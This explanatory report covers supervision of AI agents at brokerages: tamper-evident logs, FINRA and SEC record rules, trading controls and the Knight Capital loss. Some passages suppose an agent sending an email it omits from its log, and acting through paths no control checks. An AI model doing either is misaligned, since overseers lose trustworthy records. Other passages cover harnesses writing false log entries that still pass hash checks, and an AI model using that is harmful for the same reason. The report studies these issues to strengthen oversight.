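None of these protections can reveal an action that never entered the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which proposes another protected log, explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal. *Mandato*, by contrast, claims that an auditor can verify completeness as well as integrity, but this can be true only of decisions that passed through Mandato's own checkpoint.

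*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses two possible histories to prove that an agent's log alone cannot confirm that a person approved every email the agent sent. In the first, the agent sends two emails, both with valid approval. In the second, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of the log. Both histories produce the same log with valid signatures, so no method that reads only the log can distinguish them.

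In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log kept by aider, a coding harness, and then made aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The log still passed the hash-chain check all 28 times. The researchers also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

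Logs can be incomplete even when nobody is being dishonest. Another coding harness, SWE-agent, refuses a reply that contains several tool calls and asks the model for a single one, but it did not save the refused reply or the refusal. Dai and colleagues found such gaps in 19 of 28 runs with one model. The refused calls never ran, so the gaps hid no damage, but an investigator might want to know what the agent had tried to do.

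Reading a log more carefully doesn't reliably reveal tampering. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs and asked AI models whether anyone had tampered with them. One model flagged 49 per cent of the altered logs and 5 per cent of the originals. Another flagged 85 per cent of the altered logs but also 42 per cent of the originals, which would give a compliance team many false alarms.

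A second record, written by separate software, worked much better. The researchers logged the traffic between the harness and the model from outside the harness and compared the two records. In a test whose rules they had fixed in advance, this comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 unaltered logs. Someone who controlled both records could still make them agree, so different teams should run them. Guardscope relies on the same principle, using the kernel sensor to check whether the control's log is accurate.

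A firm's mail system already keeps a second record of the emails an agent sends. Zhao recommends comparing it with the agent's log in both directions. An email in the mail system but not in the agent's log suggests that the log is incomplete. An email in the agent's log that the mail system never delivered may be a failed attempt or a false entry. The brokerage could run this comparison every night by matching recipients, times and attachment hashes. It could also compare the agent's database queries with the database's own log.

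The comparison can disprove a claim more easily than confirm one. Suppose the brokerage tells clients that a person approves every review before the agent sends it. One review delivered by the agent with no entry in a complete approval log disproves the claim. To confirm it, the firm has to match every review in the mail system with an approval and know that the agent had no other way to send email, which depends on the coverage of the firm's controls.

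Zhao's worked example, which uses invented records, includes an email whose sender the comparison cannot identify. The agent's signed log passes verification and contains three emails with attachments, but the mail system shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a path that left no log entry, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao suggests that the mail system record which program sent each message. Without that detail, a brokerage whose agent sends email from a human assistant's account could not tell which of them had sent the fourth email.

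## Broker-dealer supervision: FINRA's expectations for agent records and review

A brokerage that can record what its AI agents do must also know which of those records the law requires it to keep and who has to read them. FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, sets many of these requirements for US broker-dealers, which trade securities for clients or for themselves. It also examines its member firms and disciplines those that break the rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government regulator, must approve FINRA's rule changes and has its own record-keeping rules. Neither body had set AI-specific record-retention requirements by the summer of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026), so firms have to apply older rules to agents.

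### The rules that bind a broker

FINRA Rule 3110 requires a firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system that fits its business. The firm must write down how it supervises each type of business and the activities of its staff, and must enforce those procedures. Rule 3120 requires the firm to test the procedures and report the results to senior management every year. If the written procedures cover emails that brokers write but not emails that AI agents send, this test should reveal the gap.

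FINRA Rule 4511 requires firms to make and preserve the records that FINRA and SEC rules call for. SEC Rule 17a-4 sets out what to preserve and for how long. It covers all communications the firm receives or sends "relating to its business as such", including internal memos, and any approvals of those communications. Firms must keep these records for three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. An electronic archive must either prevent anyone from rewriting or erasing a record, or keep an audit trail of changes.

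In Regulatory Notice 24-09 (2024), FINRA reminded firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. FINRA also says in its published answers on advertising that firms are responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI system wrote them. An email that an AI agent sends to a client about an investment is therefore a record, just as it would be if a broker had typed it.

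### FINRA's suggestions for generative AI and for agents

FINRA (2025) added a separate section on generative AI to its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that this was the first of these annual reports to discuss the risks of agents. FINRA makes different suggestions for generative AI in general and for agents.

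For generative AI, FINRA suggests ongoing monitoring of prompts, responses and outputs, to confirm that a tool still works as expected and complies with the rules. It mentions several ways to do this:

- storing logs of prompts and outputs, for accountability and troubleshooting
- tracking which version of a model the firm used, and when
- having people review outputs, with regular checks for errors and bias.

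For agents, FINRA suggests that firms consider:

- how to monitor an agent's access to systems and its handling of data
- how to track its actions and decisions
- where a person should oversee or approve its work
- how to limit what it can do.

A broker that followed only the suggestions for generative AI could store every prompt and final reply but have no record of what its agents did. In the client review, the log would not include the database query or the email to the private address.

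Both sets of suggestions are guidance. FINRA states that the report creates no new legal requirements or interpretations of existing ones, and it presents the suggestions as things firms may want to consider. Some advisers describe them more strongly. Shumaker's *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services*, an alert from another law firm, tells clients that FINRA "now expects" supervisory procedures covering the full life of an AI tool. DLA Piper (2025) infers only that FINRA expects some human oversight or adapted quality testing.

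A broker would still be unwise to ignore the guidance. Rule 3110 requires reasonable supervision, and an examiner judging what is reasonable for an agent will probably start with FINRA's suggestions. The report also describes good practices that don't mention agents but apply to them, such as scanning outgoing emails and attachments for customer data and keeping logs from a broad set of systems. FINRA also recommends that firms review the default settings of suppliers' products against their regulatory needs, which would include settings such as Claude Cowork's telemetry.

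FINRA has since added little. It published Ruppert's note on agents on 27 January 2026, according to Sheppard Mullin's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks And Use Cases For Agentic AI* (2026). The note creates no new requirements. Saurack's *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026) reports that by July FINRA had not started to write AI-specific rules but had indicated that firms should expect more guidance and eventually rules. Its next annual report would normally appear in December 2026. Taft's *AI In The Crosshairs* (2026) describes guidance from outside FINRA, an AI risk framework for financial firms from a partnership between the US Treasury and industry.

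### An agent's email to a client

Suppose a broker asks an agent to write to a client about the firm's new view of her shares in a utility. The agent looks up her holdings, searches the research folder and opens two files. It then drafts an email saying that the firm's analysts expect the utility to cut its dividend, and sends it from the broker's account.

The broker's firm has to keep some of what this task produces, and lawyers disagree about much of the rest.

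| Item | What it shows | Does the firm have to keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sent email and attachments | What the client received | Yes, under Rule 17a-4 |
| Any approval of the email | Who allowed it, and when | Yes, under Rule 17a-4 |
| The broker's prompt | What the broker asked for | Disputed |
| Tool calls and results | Which holdings and research files the agent read | Disputed |
| Drafts and blocked attempts | Whether the agent changed the email or tried again | Disputed |
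| Model version | Which model wrote the email | No AI-specific rule; FINRA suggests tracking it |

#### Who reviews it

The type of review depends on how many retail investors receive the message. Bloomberg Tax's *FINRA Reminds Financial Firms How AI Use Poses Significant Risks* explains that a message to 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days is correspondence, which the firm reviews under Rule 3110. A message to more than 25 is a retail communication. A-Team Insight notes that a registered principal (a supervisor who has qualified with FINRA) generally has to approve a retail communication before the firm uses it.

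The email about utility shares is correspondence, so the firm can normally review it after the agent sends it. The firm also doesn't have to read every such email. FINRA criticises firms for choosing inadequate samples, which implies that adequate sampling is acceptable.

An agent can turn correspondence into a retail communication without anyone noticing. If 30 brokers each ask it to email a client about the same research report in one month, the 30 clients may receive nearly the same text. According to Bloomberg Tax, standard chatbot answers that go to more than 25 retail investors in a month are probably retail communications, and the same reasoning could apply to these emails. Each broker would know of only one email, so the firm would have to compare emails across brokers to see that a principal should have approved the text.

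A harness may ask the broker to approve the email before it goes out, but this doesn't replace a supervisor's review, because the broker is one of the people the firm has to supervise. For an approval to count as supervision, the harness would have to send the draft to a principal and store the decision with the email. Reading every draft would use up much of the time the agent saves, so the firm could instead require approval only for certain sessions, such as those in which the agent has opened unpublished research.

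#### How it reaches surveillance

If the agent sends an email through the firm's mail system, the email enters the archive and the surveillance software like any other. A reviewer sees the broker's name as the sender and may not know that an agent wrote the message.

Channels other than email need their own connection to the archive. FINRA examinations have found firms that failed to keep non-email messages even though staff had sent them through approved channels. A firm could quickly repeat this mistake if its agent writes to clients through a portal or a texting service. FINRA's *Communications with the Public* advises firms to supervise chatbot communications with investors and keep the chat sessions.

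Agents can also weaken a signal that surveillance teams already use. FINRA suggests watching for staff who start using an approved channel less, because they may have moved business conversations to a private app. If an agent sends emails from a broker's account every day, the account will look busy even after the broker has moved to another channel. The firm would have to count agent-written emails separately to notice the drop.

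A firm can have the harness add an agent identifier and a session number to each outgoing message. Surveillance software could then sort the messages by author, and a reviewer could use the session number to go from a flagged email to the session trace.

#### What a reviewer needs to reconstruct it

The trace matters because the text of the email may not reveal the problem. Suppose one of the two files was a published report and the other was a draft the research department had not released. If the dividend forecast came from the draft, one client received the firm's view before the others. The email would read the same if the forecast came from the published report, so a reviewer could not tell the two cases apart by searching its text.

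To establish what happened, a reviewer would need:

- the broker's request and any standing instructions that affected it
- the files the agent opened, and whether the firm had published each one at that time
- the text that the tools returned, or a hash of each file, in case someone has since edited the draft
- the recipient's address and where the agent found it
- earlier drafts, blocked attempts and approvals
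- a message number that matches the email in the archive.

Rule 3110 is one reason to collect these records. National Law Review's *Internal Reviews Covering the Use of AI by FINRA Associated Persons*, a law firm's alert from September 2026, says a firm that finds serious misconduct has to establish its root cause, extent and any harm to customers. It also says some staff can be expected to misuse approved AI tools for the same reasons they have broken other rules. Without the trace, the firm could show that the client received the forecast early, but not whether the broker had asked for unpublished research or the agent had picked the wrong file.

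Saurack writes that the SEC's amended privacy rule, Regulation S-P, requires a firm to notify customers within 30 days of discovering unauthorised access to their personal data, including access through a supplier. The firm must also notify customers whose sensitive data someone has probably accessed. By June 2026 the amendments applied to smaller firms as well as larger ones. If the agent had attached the wrong spreadsheet, a complete trace would show whose data went out. A firm that couldn't tell might have to notify everyone in the database the agent had searched.

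### Whether tool calls are records

*FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025), by the law firm Snell & Wilmer, argues that keeping only the outputs is not enough when a system performs a series of actions, because a broker-dealer must be able to reconstruct each step. It recommends logging intermediate tool calls, data retrieval and "decision pathways", and treating the logs as records under Rule 17a-4. In the example, the firm would then keep a record of both research files for at least three years in a protected archive.

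The law firm Snell & Wilmer says FINRA identified a growing gap between the complexity of automated systems and the trace logs that firms keep, which is a stronger claim than FINRA made. In its passage on agents, FINRA says that multi-step tasks can be difficult to trace or explain, and suggests that firms consider how to track what agents do. The passage doesn't mention Rule 17a-4 or a retention period, so Snell & Wilmer's recommendation rests on its own judgment, though it may be sensible.

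Archive Intel sells archiving software to brokers and advisers, yet its *What FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Means for AI and Recordkeeping* reads FINRA's remark about prompt logs more narrowly, as advice on governing AI systems rather than a record-keeping requirement. In its view, the duty to keep records has always applied to what the client receives. By that reasoning, the duty covers the email but not the agent's search of the research folder.

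SIFMA, the main trade association for US broker-dealers and investment banks, takes an even narrower position. In *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules*, a letter sent to the SEC in October 2025, two months before FINRA's report, SIFMA asked for an explicit exclusion of everything that goes into or comes out of AI tools, arguing that such material is not communication between natural persons. The letter doesn't name tool calls, but an exclusion that broad would cover a model's requests and the results it receives.

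SIFMA's members have an interest in keeping fewer records. In its letter, SIFMA complains that the SEC brought more than 90 cases, with more than $2.2 billion in penalties, against firms that had failed to keep business messages. SIFMA also says the SEC gave firms no credit for good-faith efforts to prevent these failures.

SIFMA's proposed wording could also exclude too much. For messages to clients, it covers communications between customers and people who must register with the broker-dealer. An agent is not such a person, so if it wrote and sent an email without a broker's involvement, a firm could argue that the email was AI output it had no duty to keep. SIFMA probably did not intend this, and a firm that sends the email from a broker's account would have a weaker argument. But if the SEC adopted the proposal, it would have to close the gap, because clients need a record of the advice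 they receive even when an agent writes it.

#### The arguments applied to tool calls

Diamond and Sheridan's *AI Prompts and Responses* sets out the arguments for and against treating prompts and responses as records. It doesn't cover tool calls, for which some of the arguments are stronger and others weaker.

Much depends on whether the item is a communication. Diamond and Sheridan compare a prompt to a search query or a spreadsheet calculation, which firms do not normally keep as communications. The comparison fits a tool call even better, since a model produces it and a program carries it out. Their counterpoint, that an exchange with a chatbot looks like a conversation, does not apply to a tool call such as a request to open a file.

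Diamond and Sheridan also argue that a prompt is an indirect communication with the AI company's employees, some of whom may read it. This could apply to tool results as well, because the harness sends them to the model on the supplier's servers. To support their argument, they cite a federal court's February 2026 decision that using a generative AI system had defeated a claim of attorney-client privilege. That case concerned privilege, so it supports their record-keeping argument only indirectly. The argument would also make a firm's duties depend on where the model runs, since a model on the firm's own machines sends nothing to an outside company.

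Tool calls are more likely than some prompts to fall within the phrase "business as such". Diamond and Sheridan give the example of a compliance officer who asks ChatGPT to draft a supervisory procedure, which is arguably compliance work and not securities business. An agent that retrieves research to advise a client is much closer to the firm's core business. Courts may also read the phrase broadly. In another case from February 2026, a federal court in Illinois rejected a firm's arguments that the phrase was unconstitutionally vague and that it did not cover some texts about outside sales and compliance.

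The best argument for keeping tool calls is that the rule exists to let a regulator check how a firm reached a decision and whether anyone took a shortcut. In the example, only the tool calls and their results can show whether the agent used the unpublished draft.

On the present wording, the narrower reading is more convincing for most tool calls, because the rule covers communications and opening a file is not one. But a firm cannot safely discard the whole session trace, because some entries are probably records for other reasons. If the principal's approval of the email exists only in the harness's log, the firm has to keep that entry. If the agent posts a message to a colleague, the message is an internal communication. Messages between two agents are harder to classify, since they may serve the same purpose as an internal memo without any person reading them. If a tool call places an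 order, the rules on order records and trading controls apply as well.

#### What a firm can do in the meantime

Saurack reports that many firms are moving toward treating prompts and outputs as records without waiting for the answer. Saurack suggests doing so by default for AI interactions tied to customer information. The same default would make sense for tool calls. It would cover the email about utility shares but not a session without customer information, such as one in which an agent reformatted a lunch menu.

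A firm could also keep session traces as evidence of supervision without classifying them as records under Rule 17a-4. It could then keep the traces for less time and in a simpler format. Formal records must stay in a protected archive for the full retention period, and each missing one can be a violation. However, a firm may delete a trace after a year and then learn that an examiner considers it a record. Examiners can also ask for traces that the firm chose to keep, which may tempt some firms to keep fewer.

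Classification also affects who can store the traces. An outside company that stores a broker's required records must promise the SEC access to them, and SIFMA reports that some cloud companies refuse to do so. A broker that treats transcripts as formal records should therefore not rely on the AI supplier's copy. Before the supplier deletes the transcripts, the broker would have to export them to an archive whose operator has made the promise.

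The SEC may change the rule. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the SEC's agenda for October included a proposal to clarify or remove the "business as such" test for broker-dealers. Corso (2026), in *SEC Eyes Updates To Recordkeeping Rules For Advisers*, reported on 30 November that the SEC had told the White House it could soon propose lighter record-keeping for investment advisers, who have a separate rule. Diamond and Sheridan think the present SEC is unlikely to seek large penalties from firms that do not keep AI prompts. They warn that a later administration might disagree, and a firm cannot recreate session traces it never saved.

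EU law deals with logs more directly. Under the AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions and keep the automatically generated logs it controls for at least six months. Financial institutions keep these logs with the documents that financial law already requires. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law, in effect since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The listed uses include assessing a person's creditworthiness, so the duties could apply to an agent that evaluates loan applicants, but probably not to one that writes to clients about their shares.

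### The case for surveillance of prompts

Some suppliers of archiving and surveillance software want brokers to review prompts in the same way as emails. RegTech Analyst's *Why AI governance needs prompt-level surveillance* presents the case made by Theta Lake, which sells such software. Theta Lake argues that occasional samples miss new patterns of risk and that keyword lists were not designed to supervise AI. It also says that many firms already store prompts in IT monitoring tools, outside any supervisory process. In its own survey, 88 per cent of firms reported challenges with AI governance and data security, but these could range from a leak to an unfinished policy.

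FINRA's text describes monitoring prompts, responses and outputs as something firms may want to consider. The regulatory part of the argument overstates this. RegTech Analyst writes that firms "are expected" to do this monitoring, and its companion article, *GenAI governance tops FINRA's 2026 agenda*, relays Theta Lake's message that AI governance is now a supervisory expectation requiring demonstrable controls.

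Theta Lake has a better point about storage. A firm that keeps prompts in a debugging tool takes on the risk of holding sensitive data, and it may have to explain to an examiner why nobody in compliance read the prompts. The firm would do better to decide what to keep, who reads it and when to delete it, even if it bought no new software.

Prompt surveillance would also catch misconduct that other controls miss. The National Law Review alert lists familiar offences such as failing to report customer complaints and borrowing from customers. A broker might ask an agent to reword a client's complaint as a routine question. The reworded version would look harmless in the archive, but the prompt would show what the broker wanted. Compliance staff already know how to follow up on this kind of evidence.

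It would help much less in the utility shares example. The broker asked for an ordinary email, and the problem arose when the agent opened an unpublished file. Similarly, violations were common in Wu and Gong's experiment even though the users acted in good faith, so a reviewer who read only their requests would have found little to question. The same is true when an outsider plants an instruction in a research file.

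RegTech Analyst describes Theta Lake's product as capturing prompts and outputs, but doesn't mention tool calls. Archive Intel's advice also fits what it sells. Its software archives the notes that AI assistants write after client meetings, and it treats those notes as the urgent gap while playing down prompts. Both companies may be right, but a broker should decide which records it needs before asking a supplier.

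FINRA notes that some firms simulate an examination by asking their record-keeping supplier to produce particular records. A firm that uses agents could pick one client email that an agent sent last month and ask for the prompt, the files the agent read, any approval and the email itself. If the email included a dividend forecast, a supplier that returned only the prompt and the email could not show whether the forecast came from the published report or a draft.

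## Algorithmic trading: controls on orders, whatever produced them

When an AI agent places an order to buy or sell shares, the broker must check it before sending it to the exchange. Reviewing orders afterwards would be too late, because a trading program can send thousands before anyone reads one. Regulators therefore require limits on the orders themselves, which apply equally whether a person, a conventional program or a language model produced them.

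### Checks before an order leaves

In the US, the main requirement is Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. It binds brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange or similar platform, or that give customers such access. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), their controls must be reasonably designed to:

- reject orders that would take a customer, or the whole firm, over a credit or capital limit set in advance
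- reject orders with an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates
- block orders in securities that the firm or customer may not trade
- restrict the trading systems to approved people and accounts
- give surveillance staff an immediate report of each execution.

The broker must keep the financial limits under its exclusive control and review its controls at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

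The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) specifies the limits in more detail. It requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to apply the four limits below, shown with invented settings.

| Limit | What it blocks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Orders outside a set price range | With a 5 per cent collar, a bid of €22 for a €20 share |
| Maximum value | Orders worth too much | With a €500,000 limit, an order for 30,000 shares at €20 |
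| Maximum volume | Orders for too many shares | With a limit of 50,000 shares, an order for 100,000 shares at €1 |
| Maximum messages | Too many new, changed or cancelled orders | With a limit of 100 messages a second, the 101st |

The regulation also requires a throttle, which counts how often a trading strategy has run. After a preset number of repeats, the system switches itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. The firm must count each order toward its limits as soon as it sends the order, without waiting for a trade. To send a blocked order anyway, the firm needs its risk staff to verify the exception and a designated person to authorise it.

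The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks. A trader cannot override a hard block or avoid it by splitting the order into smaller ones. A soft block has a lower threshold and warns the trader, who may continue. ESMA recommends requiring some effort to continue, such as re-entering the order. A person re-entering an order may notice an extra zero, but an agent could re-enter the same order in a fraction of a second. The firm would therefore have to send warnings about an agent's orders to a person or rely on hard blocks.

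### Monitoring during and after trading

Some problems appear only across many orders, so EU firms must also monitor their trading in real time. The trader in charge of the algorithm does this, together with risk staff who don't report to the trader. Their systems must generate an alert within five seconds of the event that causes it.

The firm must also have "kill functionality", the regulation's term for the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue. To cancel selectively, the firm has to know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order. If several AI agents traded through one employee's account, the firm would need an identifier for each agent. Cancellation does not affect orders that have already traded, so the firm keeps those positions and any losses on them.

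After each trade, the firm continuously measures its exposure and compares its own log with records from trading venues, brokers and clearing firms. If these parties supply their records in real time, the firm must compare them in real time too. Zhao recommends the same kind of check for an agent's emails.

Surveillance for market manipulation looks for patterns that the order limits cannot detect. In spoofing, for example, a trader places large buy orders without intending to trade, waits for other buyers to raise their prices, sells to them and cancels the original orders. Each order may have an acceptable price and size. The surveillance system therefore has to cover all the firm's orders, including cancelled ones, and be able to replay them. It must produce alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if the process is partly manual. The firm reviews the system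 every year, including how well it limits false alarms and missed cases.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a large US broker-dealer that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of faulty software. The SEC's account, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), comes from a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

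The fault was in SMARS, a program that took a customer's order (the parent order) and sent one or more smaller child orders to trading venues to fill it. SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending child orders once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

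In July 2012 Knight replaced Power Peg with new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight installed the new code on seven of SMARS's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. When the programme opened on 1 August, orders with the flag activated Power Peg on that server. Without a working counter, Power Peg kept sending child orders for parent orders it had already filled.

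SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million executions in about 45 minutes. Knight bought and sold more than 397 million shares in 154 companies and ended up with unwanted long positions of about $3.5 billion and unwanted short positions of about $3.15 billion. The trading also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

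| When | What happened | Missing control |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Knight moved the counter | A written rule to retest old code that remained on live servers |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician missed the eighth server | A check by a second technician |
| 1 August, from 8:01 a.m. | An internal system emailed staff about a Power Peg error | A process for treating such messages as alerts |
| After the market opened | SMARS kept filling completed orders | A comparison of orders leaving SMARS with orders entering it |
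| During the 45 minutes | Unmatched trades built up in a holding account | A firm-wide capital limit that automatically blocked new orders |
| During the 45 minutes | Managers saw the positions grow | Automatic alerts when an account exceeded its limit |
| During the 45 minutes | Staff tried to repair SMARS while it was trading | Instructions on when to disconnect it from the market |

Knight's system sent 97 emails before the market opened at 9:30, each referring to SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". The first arrived almost an hour and a half before the opening, early enough for Knight to prevent the loss. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they arrived. Nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the opening either. A firm that stores an AI agent's error messages in a log could miss a warning in the same way.

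Several of Knight's controls were in the wrong place or did not act on orders. Knight checked orders before they reached SMARS, but the fault was inside SMARS. The holding account had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. PMON, the program managers used to watch positions, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had a price collar of 9.5 per cent, but it did not apply to the 212 orders because customers had sent them before the market opened.

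The attempt to repair the system made the loss worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and further orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

A size limit on each order would probably have made little difference, because the average execution was only about 100 shares. Knight needed a limit on the total. ESMA now expects firms to compare the combined size of the child orders with the parent order, to prevent loops of this kind. An alert alone would have been too slow, because at the day's average rate SMARS would have made more than 7,000 trades in the five seconds that the EU regulation allows for an alert.

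The SEC's rule was already in force in 2012, and Knight had concluded that it complied. In its assessment, Knight mostly listed its controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when another of its systems used test data to quote live prices, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. It corrected that system but did not check whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

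Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, about 2.6 per cent of its trading loss, and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### Whether to watch the output or explain the model

Someone who didn't understand Power Peg could still see that 212 orders should not produce 4 million trades. In *AI in Trading* (2026), FMSB, a standards body whose members include trading firms, applies similar reasoning to AI. It argues that attempts to explain how complex models work internally will reach practical limits, and recommends that firms concentrate on monitoring what models produce and on independent controls. Price collars and size limits already sit between the AI model's output and the market, so they cap the damage the model can do, whatever its reasoning.

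FMSB's members would benefit from this approach, which needs no separate rules for AI. But the Knight case supports the argument when losses are sudden. A limit is less useful against a strategy that loses money slowly, or against manipulation through ordinary-looking orders.

In addition to output monitoring, ESMA says that algorithms should be explainable and that a firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. A language model's session trace could show whether an employee had asked for orders that resemble spoofing, but not why the model chose a particular trade.

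### Whether the rules cover an agent's orders

The US rule makes no exception for orders from an AI agent, and it does not mention algorithms. It applies to the broker that gives the order access to the exchange. On 1 August, for example, Knight was handling orders that other brokers had sent it for their retail customers. If one of those customers had used an AI agent, Knight would have had the same duty to check the order.

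In the US, the people who set up the agent may also need to register. FINRA's guidance page *Market Access Rule* refers firms to a notice about a registration requirement for staff who design, develop or significantly modify algorithmic trading strategies. The requirement could cover an employee who writes an agent's standing instructions, if those instructions amount to a strategy.

In the EU, trading is algorithmic if a computer algorithm automatically determines any detail of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, other than where to send it. ESMA says this holds even if a human approves the order. Suppose an agent at a brokerage suggests that a client sell some utility shares. If the broker then decides the quantity and price and enters the order by hand, the trade is not algorithmic. If the agent fills in the order and the broker only clicks "approve", the trade is algorithmic,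 and the firm needs the full set of limits and monitoring.

ESMA's briefing is not binding, but it is a good guide to how national regulators will read the law. It also says that a firm remains responsible when it uses another company's algorithm, and must be able to suspend trading without that company's consent. A brokerage whose agent runs on a supplier's servers would therefore need its own way to cut the agent off from the order system.

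Testing may be harder, because a firm must retest an algorithm after a material change. ESMA's examples of such changes include retraining a machine-learning component and replacing an outside provider. An update to a hosted language model would probably count too, so the firm would need to know when its supplier changes the model. ESMA also warns that small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

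The EU's AI Act adds little for now. ESMA notes that the Act does not currently treat AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk, though the list of high-risk uses is reviewed annually. An agent that deals directly with people may have to disclose that it is an AI system.

The EU regulation on algorithmic trading also forms part of UK law, according to *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls*, an article by the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has not announced separate trading rules for agents. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, its chief executive, Rathi (2026), predicted that agents would support trading workflows and said accountability for regulated activities "must remain clear". He promised a publication on good and poor AI practice later in the year. In July, a review led by an FCA executive director recommended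 that the regulator monitor the shift to autonomous models, according to MLex's *UK finance regulator told to prepare for increasingly capable AI* (2026).

It is less clear how many agents already place orders. FMSB wrote in February 2026 that, to its knowledge, generative AI was not being used for direct trading in wholesale markets, where AI mostly supplies forecasts or other inputs to conventional software. In the same month, ESMA wrote that some firms use advanced AI, which can include generative AI, to produce trading signals that conventional software then turns into orders, often without human intervention. Together, these statements suggest that a language model can influence a trade without placing the order. Retail markets may be moving faster. Carolan, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, notes that several retail brokerages have recently launched tools that let AI agents trade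 for clients.

Even firms that have used trading algorithms for years do not always control them well. ESMA's 2024 review found that most firms had pre-trade limits, but that practices differed and were not always robust. Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* reports that the FCA examined ten firms and found weaknesses in governance, testing, deployment and surveillance. AI agents could make surveillance harder. A report summarised on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, warns that current systems may miss manipulation that arises unintentionally when several agents interact.

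### Payments and advice

Limits work well for orders because an order has a fixed format, with a security, a quantity and usually a price, and software can compare each with a set value. Orders also leave through connections that the broker controls, and the exchange keeps its own record of them. Most of an office agent's other actions lack these features. A database query can return one client's record or every client's, and a file edit can correct a comma or change the meaning of a contract. The guardscope experiment showed that an agent can also act through paths that no control checks.

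A payment is close enough to an order for the same controls to work. Suppose the brokerage lets an agent pay out clients' withdrawals. It could set these limits:

- no more than $10,000 in one payment
- no more than $50,000 a day across all payments by the agent
- payments only to a bank account already on the client's record
- no second payment of the same amount to the same account within a day without human approval.

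If a fault made the agent repeat a $9,000 withdrawal 40 times, each payment would be within the limit on single payments, but the rule on duplicates would stop the second one. If the amounts varied enough to avoid that rule, the daily limit would still stop the agent after about five payments. The brokerage could lose up to $50,000 a day, but it would know that figure in advance. The limit would take effect before anyone had to work out whether the cause was a bug, a planted instruction or a dishonest employee.

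The brokerage should apply the limits in its payment system, where the agent cannot change them. The daily total should cover every session, or the agent could exceed it by starting another. The firm could cancel payments it had not yet sent, much as it can cancel orders, but recovering money already sent would be harder.

Advice to a client has no comparable limit. If the agent emails a retired client and recommends that she sell her utility shares and put the proceeds into a single biotechnology company, the email contains no price or quantity to check. Whether the advice is suitable depends on her age, income, other savings and willingness to take risks, so the same advice might be reasonable for another client.

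The trading limits wouldn't protect her either, because the harm comes from the advice that leads to the order. If she follows the advice, her broker receives a valid $40,000 order that she has authorised, at the market price and well within any limit on price or size.

A firm can still restrict an email's recipients, prevent the agent from recommending particular products, or hold messages for the communications review that brokers already carry out. Stopping the agent would prevent further emails but would not recall those it had sent. The brokerage could also cap emails with recommendations at 20 a day, which would limit how many clients received bad advice before a supervisor read a sample, but not how much each client could lose.

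## Agents using staff credentials: a hospital breach and the response of US banks

In 2017 Memorial Healthcare System, a non-profit with six hospitals in South Florida, paid the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) $5.5 million to settle a case about access to patient records. The login of a former employee of an affiliated doctors' practice still worked, so Memorial's software let someone sign in with it every day for about a year, and nobody noticed. An AI agent that reads patients' charts under a clinician's login is hard to supervise for a similar reason, because the records system treats everything the agent does as the clinician's own work.

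### The breach at Memorial

The misuse of the former employee's login lasted from April 2011 to April 2012 and affected 80,000 people, according to HHS's *$5.5 million HIPAA settlement shines light on the importance of audit controls* (2017). Other users had also looked at records improperly, which brought the total to 115,143 people. The data included names, dates of birth and social security numbers.

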